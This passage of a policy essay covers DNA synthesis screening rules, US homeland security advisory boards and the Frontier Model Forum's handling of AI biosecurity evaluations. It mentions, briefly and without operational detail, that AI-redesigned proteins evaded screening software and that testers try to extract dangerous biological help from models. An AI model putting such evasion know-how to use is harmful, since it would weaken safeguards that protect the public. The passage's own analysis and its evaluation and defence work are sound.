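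AI companies have joined the campaign for compulsory screening, which an open letter of 3 June 2026 called for (GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). The signatories include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, as well as leaders of companies that make DNA. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped to organise the letter, lists them in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). An AI developer has little to lose by supporting screening, because DNA suppliers would do the work and a check on orders might catch some misuse that the developer's own safeguards had missed. The DNA makers' signatures are stronger evidence of support, since those companies would have to pay for the screening.

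### From guidance to a condition of funding

NSABB recommended in 2006 that the government work out how suppliers should screen orders, and in 2010 the health department issued its first guidance, which was voluntary and covered double-stranded DNA. The 2023 version was also voluntary, but it added single-stranded DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines, and extended some of the responsibility to customers. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* explains that everyone who passes on a worrying sequence should verify the recipient and keep a record of the transfer.

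The Biden administration then used a condition on grants, as NIH had for recombinant DNA in 1976. The president's executive order on AI led to the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) from OSTP, the White House science office. The framework regulated buyers in order to influence suppliers. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, scientists with federal life-science funding could buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from suppliers that followed the framework.

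Suppliers attested to their own compliance. A typical example is *Sequence Screening*, a page from Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron, the company that now owns one of the consortium's founders. The company "attests that it is compliant" and promises to update the statement as soon as possible if that changes. The statement cites the 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

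On 5 May 2025, days after the buying rule was due to take effect, Trump's Executive Order 14292 told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they took 18 months. Meanwhile, the second stage of the old framework was due to begin on 13 October 2026. Suppliers were then to look beyond regulated pathogens to any sequence known to make an organism harmful. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a group of federal agencies was supposed to define these sequences beforehand. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, wrote on 2 October that the promised guidance had not appeared. A company trying to comply would have had to guess which sequences the government meant, under a framework it had already said it would replace.

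### The policy of November 2026

The replacement came on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, describes it. The policy still works through federal funding, but a supplier's own assurance is no longer enough. Scientists with federal life-science money will have to buy from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the sequence) with software that NIST has verified. It must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

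NIST will handle most of the tasks, including writing the standards, maintaining the list of sequences of concern, and testing both software and suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. The testing fills a gap left by the IGSC, which tested its members only once. The verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns that they can't resolve.

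Reporting refused orders matters because an attacker can try another supplier. Suppose, for illustration, that each supplier catches 90 per cent of dangerous orders and an attacker tries five in turn. If the results are independent and the suppliers don't share information, the chance that all five refuse is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 per cent, so the attacker has about a 41 per cent chance of success. If the first refusal leads to a visit from the FBI, the attacker may never make the later attempts. The same reasoning holds for any detection rate below 100 per cent.

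New benchtop synthesisers must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many older machines already in laboratories (quoted in 王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting in Science). The policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins but doesn't require it. Monrad and colleagues say that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing these machines.

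Penalties apply mainly to funding recipients, who can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Compliance is also subject to the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

As of mid-November 2026, screening in the United States still relies on the consortium's protocol, the health department's guidance and each company's own sense of responsibility. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days and reaches full force in October 2027. No supplier can qualify until NIST has verified software for it to use, and NIST's duties depend on available funding. Drew Endy of Stanford University, also quoted by 王, welcomes the change from voluntary to verified screening but doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much so quickly.

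Even once fully in effect, the policy won't cover private buyers. A supplier that loses its certification loses its federally funded customers, so the sanction *F* depends on how much profit they bring in. A supplier that makes $10 million a year in profit, and for which screening would cost $1.5 million a year including lost orders, will comply if half of its profit comes from federally funded laboratories, because refusing would cost it $5 million. If only a tenth does, refusing would cost it $1 million, and it is better off giving up those customers. The rule is weakest for suppliers that sell mainly to private buyers, which are also the ones an attacker without a grant would be most likely to approach.

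NTI points out that the policy also lets a supplier screen only its federally funded customers, although the stated hope is that screening will spread to all orders. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology shares that hope. He considers the policy a good start but sees its limited coverage and 50-nucleotide minimum as weaknesses. Gronvall objects more broadly that making DNA from scratch is only one way to produce a dangerous pathogen. She would spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate.

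### Bills in Congress and rules abroad

Only legislation can reach every American supplier. Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) with Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar on 29 January 2026. The bill would have the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). It would also set up a "sandbox" at NIST for testing biosecurity tools. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* adds that the bill provides for audits and adversarial tests and covers every company selling to customers in the United States. A separate bill would direct NIST to write technical standards.

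Congress has not passed any of this. NTI wants sponsors to merge S. 3741 with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. Under NTI's plan, the Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules and then review them every two years. A statute would also last longer than the November policy, which any later administration can rewrite. California considered its own requirements in Assembly Bill 1864. Gammack gave the state credit for trying but preferred a national law, because suppliers would struggle with rules that differ from state to state and customers could easily order from elsewhere.

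The British government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024 for suppliers, makers of benchtop machines and their customers. The American guidance of 2023 is also voluntary. In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a standard for synthetic genes, ISO 20688-2, which includes biosecurity screening. ISO can't make anyone use it, but a government or a large customer can write it into a contract. An outside auditor can also certify a supplier against it, which is much more useful to a buyer than the supplier's own assurance.

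The European Union may go further than either country. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening of sensitive orders and customers compulsory. It will become law only if the European Parliament and the member states approve it.

Hopkins expects American purchasing power to spread screening abroad faster than diplomacy would, because foreign suppliers that want American customers will have to meet American requirements. This is plausible for companies that export, but a supplier that sells only in its home market can ignore those requirements.

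### IBBIS, the AIxBio Global Forum and the UK council

The IGSC is an association of suppliers. As screening came to involve governments, software developers and AI companies, other bodies took over parts of the work.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) is an independent non-profit in Geneva that grew out of NTI's work and opened in 2024. Its staff work closely with suppliers, but suppliers have no votes because it isn't a membership association. Philanthropy has funded most of its work. Its best-known product is the Common Mechanism, free and open-source screening software that any supplier can run. This lowers *c* for small companies and weakens the excuse that screening is only for firms that can afford it.

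Dependence on donors avoids one conflict of interest, since no supplier can threaten to withdraw its membership fee. However, a donor can lose interest. Monrad and colleagues write that Sentinel Bio might give screening a lower priority if technical advances made it less effective. That's a sensible policy for a donor, but a supplier that relied on donated software would still need somebody to maintain it. The field is also small. For example, Tessa Alexanian, who spent several years building the Common Mechanism, joined Sentinel Bio in November 2026 to run its DNA security programme.

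NTI's AIxBio Global Forum brings together experts from several countries to discuss AI tools that help people design biological molecules. Teran, in *NTI*, describes two working groups that met online in autumn 2024, with more than 50 participants between them from major AI companies, universities and biosecurity organisations. One group, on safeguards for design tools, suggested attaching information to a design about how the user made it, which a DNA supplier could check when the order arrived. It also suggested screening designs by predicted function as well as by resemblance to known threats. The other group asked for standard ways to test AI models for biological risks, including tests by outside parties.

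The Forum's public output is fairly general advice. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, drafted in association with the Forum, calls on governments, industry and others to develop safeguards together. More than 40 people signed it, including James Diggans of the DNA maker Twist Bioscience, Anjali Gopal of Anthropic and Piers Millett of IBBIS. Very few of the others worked for companies. The statement lists affiliations for identification only, so it does not bind employers such as Twist or Anthropic. This probably made it easier for company scientists to sign.

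Ministers announced the UK Biosecurity Leadership Council, a government body, in the Biological Security Strategy of June 2023 to help officials work with industry and academic scientists on responsible innovation. Like the other two bodies, it can advise suppliers but can't compel them. Its one advantage over those bodies is that the government it advises could turn its advice into law.

### Repairing the software and guarding the data

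In October 2025, Science published a study led by researchers at Microsoft that tested the software suppliers use to screen orders. Some protein sequences that AI had redesigned could get past the software in computer-based tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The researchers did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous.

The team handled the discovery as security researchers handle a flaw in a web browser, telling the people who could repair it before telling the public. It worked with suppliers, developers of screening software and IBBIS. The developers wrote and distributed fixes before the paper came out. No regulator ordered any of this. The process went well largely because the companies were few, already knew one another, and all wanted a quick repair. Competitors had little to gain from withholding a fix, because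 a disaster at any supplier could discredit them all.

The repair reached only companies that already screened orders and kept their software up to date. Monrad and colleagues warn that newer AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate without further patches. Hindustan Times adds that somebody has to pay for regular updates and check that suppliers install them. The 2025 repair relied on goodwill and on Microsoft's willingness to spend money on another industry's problem. Under the November policy, NIST will do the checking if it gets the funds.

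The researchers also had to decide what to publish. Other scientists needed the data and code to check the study, but some of that material was an information hazard. The researchers set up a system for restricted sharing, which officials had not managed to do for the flu papers of 2011, and Science accepted it. The paper itself is open to everyone. IBBIS runs the system and holds the sensitive material in tiers, with stricter conditions for the more hazardous files. Applicants have to show who they are and why they need the material, and those who succeed sign an agreement on how they will use it. Files can be released later if they stop being dangerous. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to cover the running costs.

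Tiered access is a clear improvement on the all-or-nothing choice that NSABB faced, but it lets a private organisation decide who may check a scientific claim, using money from the company that made the claim. The conflict of interest is mild here because Microsoft doesn't sell DNA and has no obvious reason to hide a weakness it announced itself. It would be much more serious if a supplier paid for the archive and the files showed its own screening failing. Someone other than the supplier would then need to choose the reviewers, and rejected applicants would need a way to appeal.

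## Homeland Security boards on AI and cyber incidents

No government created the DNA suppliers' consortium or IBBIS, so no minister can close them. In the first three months of 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) emptied or closed three of its advisory bodies that included both officials and people from companies. The AI Safety and Security Board advised on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, pipelines and telephone networks. The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated major hacks. The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council gave companies and agencies a private place to discuss threats.

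### The AI Safety and Security Board

In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden directed the homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, to set up the AI board. He also directed DHS to reduce the risk of people using AI to create weapons of mass destruction, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS establishes AI Safety and Security Board*. The board had the narrower job of advising on the safe use of AI in essential services and on preparing for disruptions that AI might cause.

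Mayorkas chaired the board and chose its 22 members, whom SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024) lists.

| Sector | Seats | Where the members worked |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | 10 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, AMD, IBM, Cisco, Adobe |
| Other companies | 3 | Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum, Northrop Grumman |
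| Government | 3 | White House science office, State of Maryland, City of Seattle |
| Civil society and research | 6 | Three civil and digital rights groups, Humane Intelligence, Brookings Institution, Stanford University |

All 13 company members were chief executives. Chief executives can commit their companies to a policy, which engineers can't, but they usually know much less than engineers about how an attack would work. The board planned to meet in early May 2024 and then once a quarter, so its members' staff probably did most of the detailed work.

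When DHS announced the members, critics complained that technology companies dominated the list. Mayorkas later said that he had looked for leaders who together would represent every part of the "ecosystem" of AI in critical infrastructure. That goal explains why airlines and oil companies had seats, but not why company executives needed a majority. Maya Wiley, who led one of the civil rights groups, said that any such board needed a civil rights perspective. But three rights groups were a limited counterweight on sabotage, which is not their usual subject.

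Mayorkas left social media companies off the AI board, which excluded Meta and X. Meta was then the best-known American developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download and remove the safeguards from. If Meta had been a member, its engineers would have had to defend releasing such models, a practice that matters a great deal for misuse.

### The framework of November 2024

The board concluded that everyone involved in putting AI into infrastructure needed clearer guidance on who was responsible for what, according to the Homeland Security Digital Library's *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*. DHS and the board responded by publishing the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* on 14 November 2024. Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) describes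 the framework as developed "by and for" the organisations at each layer of the AI supply chain. Many of the companies it advises therefore helped to write it.

Government Technology's *DHS Issues Guidance on Adopting AI in Critical Infrastructure* sets out what the framework asks of each group:

- Cloud and computing providers should control access to the systems where developers build AI, protect their data centres, monitor for anomalies and provide a way to report suspicious activity.
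- AI developers should design for security from the start, keep their models in line with human values, test for biases and possible failures, and support independent assessments.
- Infrastructure operators should secure the AI they use, protect customers' data, be open about where they use AI, and tell developers how it performs.
- Civil society groups and universities should help to develop standards and study AI's effects on society.
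- Governments should use AI responsibly, support standards and cooperate with other countries.

The framework groups the dangers into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and flaws in design. Only the attacks are misuse, and most of them would be far from catastrophic. An attacker who used AI to find a way into the control systems of several power companies might cause a catastrophe. Most relevant to that case, DHS asked developers to evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities. Controlling access also matters, since someone who stole a model could run it without the developer's monitoring. Much of the other advice, such as testing for bias, would be worth following even if nobody misused AI.

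The framework was entirely voluntary. Mayorkas told reporters that he expected the board's members to implement the guidelines and persuade others to do the same. He added that wide adoption might delay or prevent premature regulation that would "suffocate our inventiveness". Biotechnology firms had hoped for a similar bargain in the 1970s, but here the official in charge offered it. The offer gave companies a reason to say they followed the framework and to prefer a text that was easy to comply with.

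There is little evidence that anyone changed their behaviour because of the framework. Morrison Foerster (2025), a law firm, considered it more targeted and practical than earlier federal guidance. Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive and a member of the board, called it "a powerful tool" in a statement quoted in IBM's *DHS*. Neither comment shows that companies adopted it. The large developers already tested their models and employed security teams, so they could truthfully claim to follow much of the framework without doing anything new. DHS also had less than ten weeks to promote it before the administration changed.

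### How the Cyber Safety Review Board worked

Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in 2021, and it began work in February 2022. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, funded and staffed the board. CISA's director appointed the board's members, who were senior officials and private-sector experts. The experts served as special government employees, not as representatives of their companies.

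The board couldn't choose its own cases. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) explains that the president, the homeland security secretary or CISA's director could assign it an incident. A hack serious enough for the government to set up a special coordination group also triggered a review. Officials considered how much harm an incident had done, whether it had exposed wider weaknesses, and whether the board could add to what others had already found.

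That control affected the board's first review. Biden's order had told the board to start with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies used a software company's updates to enter federal agencies. The White House and DHS instead assigned it a dangerous flaw in Log4j, a piece of free software that countless other programs used. They may have been right about the urgency, since attackers were still exploiting the flaw nearly two years later. But the change meant that the board never reviewed one of the government's worst security failures. CISA's director could hardly judge impartially whether the board should examine an incident that CISA had handled badly.

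The second review covered Lapsus$, an extortion group that broke into companies partly by taking over people's phone numbers. In November 2023 the Federal Communications Commission adopted rules against such takeovers, and its chair said the commission was acting on the board's recommendation. Phone companies had to follow the rules, though they could have ignored the board.

The board had no power to demand evidence. People from about 100 organisations helped with the first two reviews voluntarily. The Biden administration asked Congress to let the board issue subpoenas for information it couldn't get by asking, with only the federal members voting on them. In testimony to a Senate committee, Herr (2024) discussed how the board could be independent of conflicts of interest in industry and government. At the same hearing, he called the subpoena "a basic and useful mechanism" (The Washington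 Times, 2024). Congress didn't pass the proposal.

### The Microsoft review

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the American ambassador to China. The hackers had obtained a signing key, which certifies that login tokens are genuine, and used it to forge tokens that gave them access to other people's mailboxes.

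The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) traces the errors that made this possible. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. It had been replacing its keys by hand, but it stopped after a large outage in 2021 and had no automatic system ready to take over, so the old key still worked. The key should have opened only consumer accounts, but a second flaw let it open business and government accounts too. Together, the two flaws let the hackers reach almost any account on the service in the world.

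The State Department noticed the break-in before Microsoft did. Its staff had written an alert, called "Big Yellow Taxi", that searched a log of who had opened which messages. Microsoft provided that log only to customers who paid for a premium service. By the time the department noticed the break-in, the hackers had spent weeks in some mailboxes. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

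This was espionage, and nobody is known to have died because of it. It is relevant to catastrophic misuse because hospitals, utilities and governments depend on a few cloud companies, and access like this would be as useful to saboteurs as it was to spies.

The board interviewed 20 organisations over about seven months. It concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

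The board's questions also led Microsoft to correct the public record. In September 2023 the company had published a blog post saying that the hackers had probably stolen the key from a file saved when a system crashed. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence that the key had been in such a file. In November it told the board that the post was wrong, but it left the post online unchanged. It said that the errors were "not material" and, when the board asked about a correction, that its deliberations were covered by legal privilege. The board kept asking, and Microsoft corrected the post on 12 March 2024, eight days before the date on the board's report.

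Subpoena power probably wouldn't have settled that dispute any faster, because a subpoena doesn't normally override legal privilege. Microsoft's customers needed to know that the cause was still unknown, and a public report might reveal that the company hadn't told them. Microsoft also sells a great deal to the federal government, so refusing outright to cooperate would have been risky. A small software company with no federal contracts might have found it easier to refuse.

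### Competitors as judges and witnesses

The board's deputy chair, Heather Adkins, withdrew from the review. She was head of security engineering at Google, which competes with Microsoft in several businesses. DHS recused four of the board's 16 members in all, on the advice of its ethics lawyers. Robert Silvers, the DHS official who chaired the board, told Lawfare that the other 12 had enough talent to produce a strong review.

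Eight of those twelve were federal officials. The other four worked for Truist Bank, Verizon, the non-profit Center for Internet Security and the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator. Silverado's head, Dmitri Alperovitch, took over as deputy chair. He had co-founded CrowdStrike, which competes with Microsoft in security software, but had left in 2020. The ethics lawyers found he had no conflict of interest.

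Recusal kept Microsoft's largest competitors off the panel, but Google, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and CrowdStrike all gave information to the board. The board criticised Microsoft partly because other cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked. Those companies had a reason to describe their own security favourably, and the board couldn't compel them to prove their claims. But the main findings don't depend on these claims, because Microsoft acknowledged that the key was out of date and that a customer had discovered the break-in.

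Google stood to gain from criticism of Microsoft, but some of the board's advice would cost every cloud company money. For example, the board recommended that they stop charging customers for basic security logs and keep the logs for at least six months. An employee of any cloud company would have had a reason to oppose that, so the recusals probably made the general advice stronger and the criticism of Microsoft fairer.

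The board's government officials also had interests that the recusal rules weren't designed to catch. They represented their departments, some of which had written the government's security requirements for cloud services. The board found that these requirements did not consistently require sound handling of keys, and it devoted five of its 25 recommendations to federal standards. It criticized the requirements much more gently than it criticized Microsoft.

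Representative Andrew Garbarino, a Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, thought the whole arrangement was unsound. In MeriTalk's *Rep. Garbarino Wants More Transparent Cyber Safety Review Board*, he warns that people in industry might try to please CISA's director to get a seat on the board, where they could investigate competitors, and that companies might refuse to share information with a board made up of their rivals. Microsoft's cooperation is some evidence against the second point, but Microsoft is only one company and had unusually strong reasons to cooperate.

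Garbarino's complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. The report listed the members who took part and their employers, but Congress and the public couldn't see how CISA chose members or decided on recusals. DHS could easily have published the reason for each recusal and for each decision to let a member with ties to the industry stay.

Like the other advisory bodies, the board could not penalize a company that ignored it. As a mild penalty, it recommended that CISA check each year which security practices the large cloud companies had adopted and publish the results, naming any company that refused to answer. Publicity had already put Microsoft under some pressure. At a House hearing in June 2024, its president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024) says he has seen significant effort by Microsoft to improve its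 security. Joyce had sat on the board, but he was writing only days after the report came out, too soon to tell whether the report had made a difference.

Microsoft kept its standing with DHS after the report. In late April 2024, a few weeks after the report appeared, Mayorkas announced that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, would join the AI board. A board on AI in infrastructure could hardly leave out one of the largest cloud companies, so a seat on it was of little use as a reward for good security.

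### The dismissals of January 2025

On 20 January 2025, President Trump's first day back in office, the acting homeland security secretary, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed the members of every DHS advisory committee, including the AI board. His memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. Trump also revoked the executive order that had created the AI board, so the board lost its legal basis too.

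The Cyber Safety Review Board was in the middle of its fourth review, an investigation of Salt Typhoon that it had begun late in 2024. Salt Typhoon, a group backed by the Chinese government, had broken into at least nine American telecommunications companies. The targets included Trump and his vice-president, JD Vance, as well as associates of Kamala Harris. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told The Record that losing the board's private-sector experts could have an "operational impact", because they offered insights that people who had only worked in government could not.

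Republicans in Congress defended the dismissals. Mark Green, who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, argued that the Biden administration had appointed the members and that Trump's officials should be free to decide the board's future. This is a fair argument for choosing new members, but a weaker one for stopping an investigation halfway, especially one into an attack on Trump's own phone.

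A DHS spokesperson gave a broader reason, saying the department would no longer tolerate committees whose agendas undermined national security or the president's agenda. In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), a former adviser to two of the department's committees predicted that their replacements would tell DHS what it wanted to hear.

The Cyber Safety Review Board has not yet tested that prediction. Huffman invited the dismissed members to reapply, and Deputy Secretary Troy Edgar said in February 2025 that the department would reinstate the board "at the right time". MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Push to Revive Cyber Safety Review Board* reports that four senators were still asking for its reinstatement at the end of May. DHS has apparently announced nothing since.

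### The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council

DHS set up the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) in March 2006. It served mainly as a legal framework for many separate groups in which operators of water systems, power grids and telephone networks met officials from CISA, the FBI and the intelligence agencies. Without it, an agency that asked a group of companies for joint advice could unintentionally create a committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Such committees' meetings are normally open, and few utilities would describe their weaknesses in public.

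The homeland security secretary can exempt advisory committees from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. According to a 2024 CISA notice, every secretary had used this power for the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). As a result, outsiders couldn't check whether companies were using the meetings to warn officials about threats or to lobby them.

In March 2025 the new secretary, Kristi Noem, ended the council, six months after her predecessor renewed its charter. Companies could still speak to officials individually, but they lost the protected setting for joint discussions. Smart Cities Dive reports that the abrupt decision frustrated and alarmed infrastructure operators. In April 2026 the promised replacement had still not appeared, and cuts had hit the CISA division that had supported the council. Federal News Network's *CISA cyber partnerships face 'standstill'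 amid cuts* (2026) describes the effects.

Companies also formed a body of their own, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure. *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (Geller, 2026) reported its launch in May 2026 and said its main aim was to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis. It has since grown from nine founding companies to nearly 50 in six sectors and turned its attention to threats from AI, according to T&D World's *Cross-Industry Response*. No secretary can dissolve the alliance, but it can't give its members secret intelligence, and no officials are required to listen to its advice.

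The government's replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), came on 1 July 2026 under a new secretary, Markwayne Mullin. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* describes four kinds of council, which cover individual sectors, industries, regions, and threats that cross sectors. CISA manages them and appoints their members from companies, trade associations, and state and local governments.

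Mullin exempted ANCHOR-CI from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. CIPAC had the same exemption throughout its 19 years, so the new body is no better protected than the old one, although CyberScoop presents the exemption as a key difference between them. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* says that ANCHOR-CI will last for two years, which means it will end in mid-2028 unless the secretary extends it.

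### What a board loses when one official can end it

The harm from closing an advisory body depends on what it was doing. The AI board had finished its framework, which companies can still read and follow, but no one now has the job of revising it. The council's work was continuous, so closing it stopped discussions immediately and left a gap of almost 16 months.

The Cyber Safety Review Board probably lost the most, because a half-finished investigation is worth much less than half of a finished one. Its members had spent weeks on the Salt Typhoon case but never published a report. The dismissals may also make the next investigation harder. Companies volunteer embarrassing information in the hope that a published report will help prevent further attacks. If one official can stop the report, a company has less reason to take part, and a board without subpoena power can't compel it to.

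Members whom the secretary can dismiss also have reason to be careful. The Microsoft report shows that such a board can still be very critical of a powerful company, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the board would have been as harsh about DHS.

Two days after the dismissals, Kemba Walden, a former acting national cyber director, urged Congress to write the board into law and make it independent of DHS. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, had already argued that only a body insulated from the market and changes of government could focus on the long term. It argued that private investigators can't replace such a body, because they have clients to consider and hacked companies have reputations to protect.

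A statute alone wouldn't protect the cyber board. The biosecurity board NSABB has one and still shrank to five members, and Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of ACIP despite legal duties tied to its advice. The law would also need to give members fixed terms and keep the budget outside the secretary's control, though these measures could protect a captured board, as they could with ACIP.

A narrower rule would avoid most of that risk. Congress could let each new administration choose its own members but require current members to finish and publish any review under way. The Microsoft review took about seven months, so a new president would not have to wait long.

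## The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work together on the safety of advanced AI. It's a private association, so the Federal Advisory Committee Act doesn't apply to it and the secretary of homeland security can't dismiss its members.

The Forum focuses on severe dangers to the public, especially cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It publishes guidance for developers, runs a private channel where members warn one another about threats, and pays for outside research.

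### Members, money and control

Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the dated list in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, and the Forum still had the same six members, all American, in June 2026. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, Chris Meserole leads it as executive director, an operating board of company representatives oversees him, and members' fees fund it. Presumably each company can replace its own representative at any time. The Forum has the tax status of a trade association, though it says it doesn't lobby. Recusal would make little sense on the operating board, because every member has a stake in almost every question.

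In September 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* listed three kinds of requirement for companies that want to join. A company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must publish guidelines for assessing and reducing their risks, with evidence that its safety reviews may delay or suspend a release. It must also take part in the Forum's work and help pay for it for at least three years.

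A company could meet the Forum's technical requirement while almost a year behind the leaders, because the Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Some prominent developers still aren't members. xAI, which makes Grok, hasn't joined, though it has published a safety framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a non-profit's report that grades AI companies. No Chinese developer is a member either, including DeepSeek. These companies may never have applied. Their absence matters because an attacker turned away by six companies can try a seventh, just as a buyer refused by some DNA suppliers can try another.

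People outside the companies have no formal say. At its launch, the Forum promised in *Our purpose* to set up an advisory board "over the coming months". In September 2024 it still promised, on its *Our mission* page, a global advisory board with members from universities and civil society. By September 2026 the page no longer included that promise. The Forum may have appointed advisers, but it does not publicize any now. INPO, by contrast, has an advisory council of outsiders even though its member utilities control it.

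The Forum's AI Safety Fund gives grants to outside researchers. It began its first round in April 2024 and announced new recipients in December 2025. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, told a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026 that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). That is between $3 million and $4 million a year, a small sum for companies of this size. Researchers who hope for another grant have some reason to be lenient toward the donors. If Pham-Kanter's findings on FDA advisers apply here, the risk of leniency is greatest for researchers with no other funding.

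### How the Forum writes its guidance

The Forum usually starts work on a publication by bringing together experts from its member companies and consulting outside specialists. Its staff then turn the discussions into an issue brief, which is typically short and tentative, or a longer technical report. By September 2026 it had published 18 briefs and five reports. The first brief, from October 2023, explained red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

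The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* says that experts do a further review of all drafts on cyberattacks before publication, because the material could help attackers. This is sensible, but outsiders can't tell why the reviewers removed something.

The technical reports mostly deal with safety frameworks, which set out how each developer will manage severe risks. A framework names the risks and sets capability thresholds, such as a model being able to give serious help with a cyberattack. The developer then tests its models against these thresholds and adds safeguards when a model crosses one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. It also acknowledges that thresholds for these threats are hard to set and test.

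The members therefore agree on what a framework should contain, but each still decides how much risk is acceptable. Two companies could follow the same guidance and reach opposite decisions about releasing the same model.

This may change if the guidance feeds into formal standards. Meserole told Congress that the Forum contributes to standards work, and cited a project at INCITS, an American standards organisation, to write a standard for managing frontier AI risks. Customers could then write that standard into contracts, as with the ISO standard for synthetic DNA, and the companies would have helped write the standard used to judge how careful they are.

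### What to publish about biological tests

Developers test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. They may question a model directly, ask specialists to try to get dangerous help from it, or compare how well people do a task with and without it. Publishing the results lets other scientists check the work, but it can also show an attacker which models are useful and for what.

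In March 2025 the Forum proposed sorting the information by audience, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*.

| Tier | Who may see it | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, general methods, models tested, main findings and limitations |
| 2 | Trusted researchers, other developers, relevant agencies and some others | Detailed threat scenarios, full methods, close analysis of results, and ways testers improved the model's performance |
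| 3 | The developer and others who must deal with the risk | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private datasets |

The results can move an item from one tier to another. For instance, a report should normally name the models, but not if that would point attackers to a serious weakness. Once a company has fixed a weakness, or after a set period such as 12 months, it can share the details more widely. The tiers at least give developers a starting point for decisions like the one NSABB faced over the bird flu papers.

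They also favour secrecy when experts disagree. Many of the experts whom the Forum consulted wanted companies to tell the public how testers had improved a model's performance, because a weak effort can make a dangerous model look harmless. But there wasn't enough agreement, so the Forum put that information in tier 2. It had decided to release information more widely only when confidence in its safety was high. That is a reasonable rule for biological weapons, but the rule also gives people who object to publication more influence than people who favour it, and a company may object for commercial reasons.

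The Forum's reasons for keeping training data private include the risk of misuse and companies' proprietary interests. A company could show that the risk of misuse applies by letting an independent reviewer see the data and confirm that publishing it would be dangerous.

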